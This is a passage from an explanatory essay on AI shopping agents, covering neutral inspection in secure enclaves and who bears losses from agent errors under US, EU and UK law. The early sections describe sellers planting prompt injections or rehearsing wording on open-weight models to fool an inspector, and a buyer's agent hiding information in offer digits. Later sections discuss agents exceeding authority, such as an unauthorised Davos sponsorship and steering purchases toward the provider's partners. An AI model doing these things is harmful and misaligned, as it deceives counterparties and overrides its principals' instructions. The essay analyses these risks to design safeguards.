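The laboratory could hide a prompt injection in its page or simply exaggerate. Stephenson and colleagues' result on budget caps applies to random errors that average zero, so it does not cover these tactics. If sellers could always push the company's agent to its $60,000 cap, the company would pay that much for methods worth $50,000 on average. Its losses would grow as sellers of worthless pages joined in.

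Basing the price on measured accuracy would remove much of the seller's opportunity to manipulate the inspector, since flattering text does not make a classifier more accurate. The inspector would still have to judge things like novelty, and the choice of model affects how easily a seller can fool it. Shumailov and colleagues note that, in practice, full attestation in a TEE requires an open model, whose weights anyone can download. A dishonest seller could then test different wording on an identical copy until it found some that fooled the model.

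A closed model would be harder to rehearse against. An independent tester could examine it and publish its hash, and the TEE could prove that the same model did the inspection. Both sides would then have to trust the tester.

### What a verdict gives away

Even a refusal can reveal useful information. Stephenson and colleagues point out that during the Second World War, news that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes. If the seed company learns that a one-page method raises accuracy to 95%, it may try to find the method on its own.

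Detailed or repeated answers reveal more. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. A price in whole dollars up to $60,000 carries about as much information as sixteen such answers, so a dishonest buyer's agent could hide a clue to the method in the digits of an offer it expected the seller to refuse. The NDAI program prevents this by releasing no offers when a deal fails. The laboratory should also limit how often one buyer can inspect the same page. Response times can leak information too, so Duddu and He make the model generate the same number of tokens every time.

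The trusted execution environment (TEE) does not stop the two agents from learning about each other. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) describes an experiment in which the seller's side could infer almost exactly how much a buyer would pay, using only the conversation with the buyer's agent. They argue that better instructions cannot prevent this, because the agent needs to describe its principal's wishes to shop. Deleting the conversation after a failed deal would not help a buyer that had already accepted a higher price. A single neutral inspector that proposed a price without haggling would avoid this leak.

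### Agreeing on the inspector

To use a single inspector, both sides must agree on a model. The laboratory might propose one that it had found tended to value methods too highly, and the company might propose one that undervalued new methods. They could test candidate models on old methods whose value both already knew, or each side could use its own agent, as Stephenson and colleagues do. With separate agents, the side with the stronger model might get the better price, as happened in Anthropic's Project Deal.

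Erasing the inspection also destroys evidence that either side might want in a dispute. Duddu and He's prototype keeps signed hashes of the inputs, the model and the answer. If the company bought the page and later claimed to have received a different one, the laboratory could show that the page's hash matched the signed one. But if the company's agent had refused a good method for a bad reason, the hashes would not show why. Keeping an encrypted transcript for an arbitrator would help, but a copy of the laboratory's secret would remain after the deal failed, and someone would have to guard the key.

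## Who is bound and who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Escrow and neutral inspection protect a buyer when the seller fails to supply what it promised, but they do not help the family in Wagman's example, because the airline supplied what the agent ordered.

Suppose the parents told their agent to book a holiday for up to $5,000 on the weekend of June 12. The agent stayed within the budget but bought $2,400 of nonrefundable flights for June 19. The family noticed two days after the purchase and cannot travel that weekend. They need to know whether they have a contract with the airline and, if so, whether anyone else has to bear the loss.

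### Does the contract bind the family?

In the United States, an AI agent's purchase almost certainly creates a binding contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they had agreed to. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, has a similar rule if the program's actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound.

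Lawyers usually treat an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it. It is not an agent in the legal sense, because legal agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and a program cannot consent, as *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains. A program also cannot pay damages. US law gives AI systems no legal personality, so a person or company has to answer for whatever an AI system buys, according to a law firm's analysis reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

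The family would probably be in the same position if a human travel agent had made the booking. A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked, including whatever the agent reasonably understands to be part of the task. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone who tells an agent to send a document overnight for up to $100. The agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service that seems less reliable. An agent who spends $150 exceeds that authority and owes the extra $50.

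An agent can also have apparent authority, which arises when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. The family gave its agent a way to pay and sent it shopping, and the airline could not see the instruction about June 12. The airline could hold the family to the booking even if the agent had no actual authority to choose June 19. The family could sue a careless human agent for the $2,400, but because this agent is software, the family would need a claim against the company that provides it.

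### Undoing the mistake

Section 10 of UETA excuses some errors people make when dealing with another party's program. Suppose the father had booked on the airline's website himself and typed the wrong date. He could escape the contract if the site gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error, he told the airline promptly, he returned what he had received, and he had not benefited from it. A page that asks him to review the booking before he pays would normally defeat his claim.

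The rule covers an error "made by the individual", but here the agent made the error. The family could argue that the agent is only their tool, so its errors are theirs, but then its chance to review the booking would probably count as theirs too.

The ordinary law of mistake doesn't help the family much either. One side's mistake usually excuses it from a contract only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. An order for June 19 looks like any other, so the airline had no reason to suspect a mistake. The family would have a better case if their agent had told the airline's chatbot that they were free only on June 12 and then ordered tickets for June 19.

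In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a similar test in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it. The other party cannot rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user could not reasonably have expected. This could protect a family whose agent paid $24,000 for a $2,400 flight, because the airline could see that the price was absurd, but the airline would have no reason to suspect a wrong date that looked plausible. The model law has no effect until a country enacts it.

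In practice, people may settle such disputes without finding out who was right. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had a stronger case than the family, because nobody had authorised the agent to buy any sponsorship.

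### When the airline's software is wrong

Sellers are responsible for their software too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

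The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning could help the family with the checked bags that the airline agent's counteroffer dropped. If that agent had said the bags were still included, the family could claim that the airline had misled them. Their claim would be weaker if the counteroffer listed the new terms and their own agent simply accepted them. They could not make the same claim about June 19, because the airline said nothing false about that date.

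### Why the bank may refuse a refund

The family would probably seek a chargeback next. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, which often credits the money provisionally and sends the dispute to the merchant's bank. The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence that the sale was proper. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides. The networks set many of the grounds for these disputes, but US law guarantees some through Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for debit cards.

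| Complaint | Credit card | Debit card | Does it fit the wrong weekend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone used the card without permission | Regulation Z usually limits the loss to $50 | Regulation E limits the loss if the customer reports it quickly | Probably not |
| The seller did not deliver as agreed | Regulation Z treats this as a billing error | Only the network's rules help | No, the airline agreed to June 19 |
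| The customer has another claim against the seller | The customer can often raise it against the bank | Only the network's rules help | Only if the airline misled the family |

Under Regulation Z, a purchase is unauthorised if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit, so apparent authority alone would defeat the family's claim. Regulation E mentions only actual authority, but its definition of an unauthorised payment excludes payments by a person to whom the customer gave the card or another means of access. According to the official commentary, a customer who lends a card to a relative who then overspends bears the whole loss, until the customer tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission.

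An agent with a payment token is in a similar position to that relative, but the comparison is imperfect because both regulations refer to a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation. A bank could argue that the family used the card themselves, through software, while the family could argue that the agent's provider was the person using it. Either way, the family had asked the agent to buy flights.

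Visa intends to keep its basic approach to disputes, which is to ask whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly, according to its product chief, Forestell (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*). He acknowledged that there are also cases where both sides did their part but "something happened in the middle". Visa is changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent such cases. Better data could show, for example, that the agent had misread a date, but Forestell did not say who would then pay.

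Bankers discussed the same gap at an industry conference in November 2026. PYMNTS's report on the conference, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. An enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That opinion did not change the law. According to Pizzolato's *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (2026), the state's acting financial regulator, Kaitlin Asrow, had earlier said she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI spreads. But the protections in the table would not refund the family's tickets.

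### What ChatGPT Wallet's terms say

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, to let its agents, called dots, pay for things. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises that users keep their card's existing protections for "eligible disputes". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives a defective item as an example and adds that merchants control returns. The family can therefore ask the airline for a refund or ask the bank to reverse the payment, but the ticket is nonrefundable and the bank has no clear reason to agree.

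OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for transactions that dots, its AI agents, make on their behalf. Users must also give appropriate guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. The section on dots contains no promise to refund an agent's mistaken purchase. These terms apply between OpenAI and its users, so they do not limit what a bank or an airline owes the user.

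The wallet's main safeguard is a review before the purchase, in which the user checks the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves the payment with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. If the screen showed June 19, the family had a fair chance to catch the mistake, and their approval would be good evidence for the airline. If it showed only "flights, $2,400", they could reasonably say they never approved the date.

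The approval screen may not last. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. If the screen disappears and the responsibility clause stays the same, the family will bear the same loss with less chance to prevent it.

### The same booking in the EU and the UK

European law gives consumers more rights, but most do not cover this trip. Someone who buys online in the EU or the UK can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, but this right excludes flights and hotel bookings for specific dates. If the agent bought the flight and hotel together as a package, the family could cancel before departure for an appropriate fee or transfer the trip to someone else.

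An EU family might have one stronger argument. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an online seller must make clear, usually through the wording of the order button, that placing an order commits the consumer to pay. If the seller doesn't, the order does not bind the consumer, and this rule covers flights. An agent that ordered through a direct connection between computers may never have been shown such a button. The directive dates from 2011, and it is unclear whether a message to the agent would count as informing the consumer.

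Banks in the EU and the UK must normally refund, by the end of the next business day, a payment that the customer did not consent to. The family consented to a budget and asked for flights, so a bank would probably treat this payment as authorised. Customers can also recover some authorised payments that a seller initiated if the amount was higher than they could reasonably have expected, but here the price was within the budget and only the date was wrong.

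British credit card customers can also claim against the card company under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, generally for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. The card company is liable only if the seller broke the contract or misled the customer, and the airline did neither.

A claim against the agent's provider would be difficult too. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money spent on a useless ticket. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. That leaves national contract and negligence law. Much will depend on the provider's terms, although consumer law can strike out unfair ones.

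### Who should bear the loss?

Wagman lists the user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options and the payment company as parties who could bear the loss, and says that no current rule determines which of them must. That accurately describes the policy debate, but in practice the family bears the loss unless they can find a rule that shifts it to someone else.

The argument for leaving the loss with the parents is that they knew which weekend they wanted, chose to use an agent and could have checked the booking. They may also have written something vague, such as "the second weekend of the school holidays", which no provider can guarantee to interpret correctly. But the family cannot inspect or repair the model, and if users always pay, the provider loses little from a mistake unless enough customers leave.

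A provider sees errors across many bookings and can fix the cause for everyone. Yao's proposal would hold the provider responsible if it let the agent make a large or irreversible commitment without asking for confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority would share the blame. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who chooses how to do a job and whose client is generally not liable for harm caused by those methods. Under this proposal, the provider would pay the family if the agent bought the nonrefundable tickets without asking. If the agent showed the family a clear summary and they approved the purchase, they would bear most or all of the loss.

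The contractor comparison is weaker for purchases than for accidents. A client may not be liable for a contractor's careless driving, but still has to honour contracts that the contractor had authority to sign. The airline could therefore keep the payment, and the family would need a separate claim against the provider. US courts are often reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially if a contract already assigns the risk. A California law, AB 316, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely because the system acted autonomously, but it does not create a right to a refund.

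Customers might also abuse a guarantee from the provider. A family that changed its plans could claim it had asked for June 12 all along. The original request would settle this, but the provider usually keeps the record of it. Yao suggests letting courts hold missing or selective records against the company that controlled them.

Making the airline pay is less unfair than it first seems, even though it could not have known about the mistake, because the family's loss is larger than the cost of the mistake to everyone combined. An airline that refunds the $2,400 and resells the seats for $2,000 loses only $400, while one that keeps the fare and resells the seats gains from the mistake. The main objection is that airlines sell nonrefundable tickets cheaply because they can count on the money. If they had to refund agents' errors, they would probably raise fares for people who enter their own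 dates correctly.

A platform that pushed June 19 to the top of its results because an airline had paid it would be more to blame than a bank that merely processed the payment. But banks already run a dispute system that customers know how to use, so a bank could refund the family first and then recover the money from the provider. The provider would have to agree to such claims in advance, and the bank would need access to the family's request. Otherwise, cardholders as a whole would pay for errors that their banks could not prevent.

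### The cheapest precaution

Wagman suggests settling the question by asking who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose an agent books the wrong date in 2% of trips like this one and each error costs the family $2,400, for an average loss of $48 per booking. The costs and success rates below are also made up.

| Precaution | Cost per booking | Share of errors caught | Average loss prevented |
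|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's software compares the dates with the request | $0.05 | 50% | $24.00 |
| The family reads the itinerary before approving it | $2.00 | 75% | $36.00 |
| The airline allows free cancellation for a day | $10.00 | 60% | $28.80 |

The provider's check is by far the best value, which is a good reason to make the provider pay if it skips the check. But the family should still read the itinerary. If the two checks work independently, the provider's check leaves an average loss of $24, and reading the itinerary prevents $18 of that at a cost of $2. If a full refund were guaranteed, the family would have no reason to read it.

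If the family bears a share s of any loss, reading the itinerary is worthwhile for them when

18s > 2, or s > 11%.

The provider could therefore cover 80% of the loss without making the family careless. It would pay $1,920 of the $2,400, and the family would pay $480.

A court would not know these numbers, and estimating them for one family could cost more than the family's tickets. Wagman therefore proposes setting the rules in advance. Clear rules would also let insurers price the risk.

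### The chip-card precedent

Card networks have changed who bears a loss before. When a US shop accepted a counterfeit card, the bank that issued the real one usually bore the loss. In October 2015 the networks changed this for most shops. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only magnetic stripes, the shop or its own bank bore the loss instead.

Shops then had a strong reason to buy new terminals. Visa reported that losses from counterfeit cards at US shops that had upgraded were 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Total fraud fell by less, because criminals could still use stolen card numbers online.

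A rule for agents could work the same way. The provider would pay if its agent bought something nonrefundable without asking. The airline would pay if it did not send the date and refund terms in a form the agent could display. The family would pay if it approved a summary that clearly showed June 19. A bank could check each of these facts without deciding what the family had wanted.

But while a shop either has a chip reader or doesn't, a provider could meet the rule with a confirmation screen that isn't useful because its customers long ago stopped reading such requests.

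The chip rule also divided losses among businesses, because US law already protected most cardholders from fraud. The family has no such protection when an agent makes a wrong purchase. Card networks could write a rule that looked neat to banks, shops and AI companies but left consumers to pay. Consumers often have no part in writing private standards, and Wagman warns that these standards are weak on liability because everyone who writes them would prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

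The networks would need a way to bind AI providers too. Banks and shops already agree to follow network rules in order to accept cards. A network that registers agents, as Mastercard does, could require their providers to accept responsibility for certain errors as a condition of registration.

### Time to change one's mind

A right to cancel would avoid the argument over fault. Since 2012, a US Department of Transportation rule has required airlines to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or let passengers cancel for free within 24 hours, for bookings made at least a week before departure. The family noticed after two days, too late to cancel under a rule like this. A three-day cancellation window for purchases by agents would have saved them the whole $2,400.

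Agents could exploit a right to cancel far more efficiently than people do. An agent could reserve ten flights for each customer, wait to see which prices fell, and cancel nine. If it did this for 1,000 families, it would hold 10,000 bookings for 1,000 trips. Airlines would respond by raising prices or refusing bookings from agents. With a $20 cancellation fee, holding nine spare bookings would cost $180 per family, but a family that cancelled one mistaken booking would still get almost all its money back.

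A longer window would also be less useful close to departure, when an airline has little time to resell the seat. For last-minute trips, requiring confirmation of the date before payment would be better.

### A responsible person behind each agent

Some proposals aim to ensure that an injured party can find someone to sue. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a registry that ties each agent to one or more identified people or companies. They point out that current protocols can prove that an agent had technical permission to act and still not show who is legally responsible for it. Riedl and Desai give a related reason for disclosure, which is that a counterparty needs to know whose agent it is dealing with to decide whether to trade.

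Registration would greatly help the seed company, which knows nothing about the seller of the wheat photographs except its keys. It would do little for the family, who already know who provides their agent and who owns the airline. Their problem is that neither clearly owes them anything. A registry could exclude small developers if joining were expensive, and it would need to stop people from registering companies with no assets.

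Zhang and Xu's proposal in *Delegation Rights* (2026) would give agents a reason to join a similar scheme. A website could refuse an uncertified agent, but it could not turn away a certified one merely for being automated. Certification would require the user's permission, a way to withdraw it, and auditable records. Zhang and Xu argue that providers spend too little on safety when other people bear part of the harm. Certification would give providers a reason to spend more, because those that failed would lose their protected access. In the holiday example, certification would ensure that the airline accepted the agent and that the order was recorded, but a certified agent could still book June 19.

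A law could also require providers to carry insurance or post a bond, much as drivers must insure their cars. This would help if the provider went bankrupt or had few assets. But a provider that made 100,000 bookings like the family's each year, with a 2% error rate, would cause $4.8 million in annual losses. If it had to pay for all of them, a $1 million bond would run out in about eleven weeks. A larger bond would favour big companies that could afford it.

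Compulsory liability insurance also pays only when the insured company is liable, so it would not help the family if the provider's terms validly left them with the loss. Lawmakers would have to decide who is responsible before making that party buy insurance. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it took reasonable care, could discourage the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

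### A duty of loyalty

A human agent must act for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai describe a buyer who sends an agent to spend $10,000 on 100 widgets. An agent who finds them for $9,000 may not bill the buyer $10,000 and keep the difference. They worry that AI agents could instead serve the company that runs them. For example, an agent whose user set a limit of $500 might find an item at both $425 and $450 and buy the more expensive one because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user might never learn about the cheaper offer.

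Wagman proposes an enforceable duty of this kind for consumer agents, with rules on disclosing paid influence, similar to those for brokers and financial advisers. OpenAI did not take a share of wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects the pressure to change as business models develop. The duty would be especially valuable because card disputes and escrow cannot detect this problem when the customer receives the right item at a price within the limit.

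Disloyalty would be hard to prove, though. A provider could say that its agent chose the $450 seller for its faster delivery or better reviews, and sometimes this would be true. Regulators could test for bias by running the same request many times with and without a commission. If the agent chose the more expensive seller much more often when that seller paid a commission, the provider would need to explain the difference.

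The duty would help the family only if a conflict of interest had influenced the booking. If the airline had paid the provider to fill seats on June 19, the family would have a strong claim. If the agent had misread the date, it would have been careless but not disloyal, and the family would need to rely on a duty of reasonable care instead. Software cannot owe either duty, so the law would have to place both on the provider.

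### When both sides are firms

Two companies whose agents trade regularly can settle most of these questions in a contract. They can require a person to confirm orders above a certain size, allow a day to correct mistakes, agree whose records count, and limit what either side can claim. Courts are more willing to enforce such terms between businesses than against consumers.

They have good reason to do so, because a business has fewer rights to fall back on than a consumer. Regulation E covers only accounts for personal or household use, and Regulation Z's billing-error rules protect consumers. In the server purchase described earlier, the company would probably have to honour the order if the seller had seen the agent's original limit and nobody had told the seller about the reduction. A contract could prevent this by stating where the seller must look up the current limit before accepting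 an order.

Section 10 of UETA gives firms a further reason to agree on checks. If both sides have adopted a procedure for catching transmission errors and only one follows it, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. Suppose every order includes a separate check total, and a fault turns an order for 100 servers into one for 1,000. If the seller's agent ignored the mismatch, the buyer could refuse the extra 900. The rule would not help if the buyer's agent had decided to order 1,000, because there would be no transmission error.

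Without such terms, a firm may be stuck with a very bad trade. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed them, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited, sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software, and found that he had not set out to exploit another trader's mistake. This approach would be harder to apply to a language model, whose developer may not know what it will trade.

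A company may also end up in a dispute with the vendor of its agent. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers. Competition authorities could investigate the company that used the agent, which might then argue with the vendor over who should have prevented the agreement. OpenAI's terms protect some business customers against certain claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, but they offer no comparable protection against bad purchases.

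A large company might negotiate better terms, but a small one probably could not. Ortutay and Sweet report Mastercard's example of a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy advertising for a launch. If the agent booked a nonrefundable campaign for the wrong month, the shop would be in much the same position as the family, but with fewer consumer rights and little more power to change the provider's terms.
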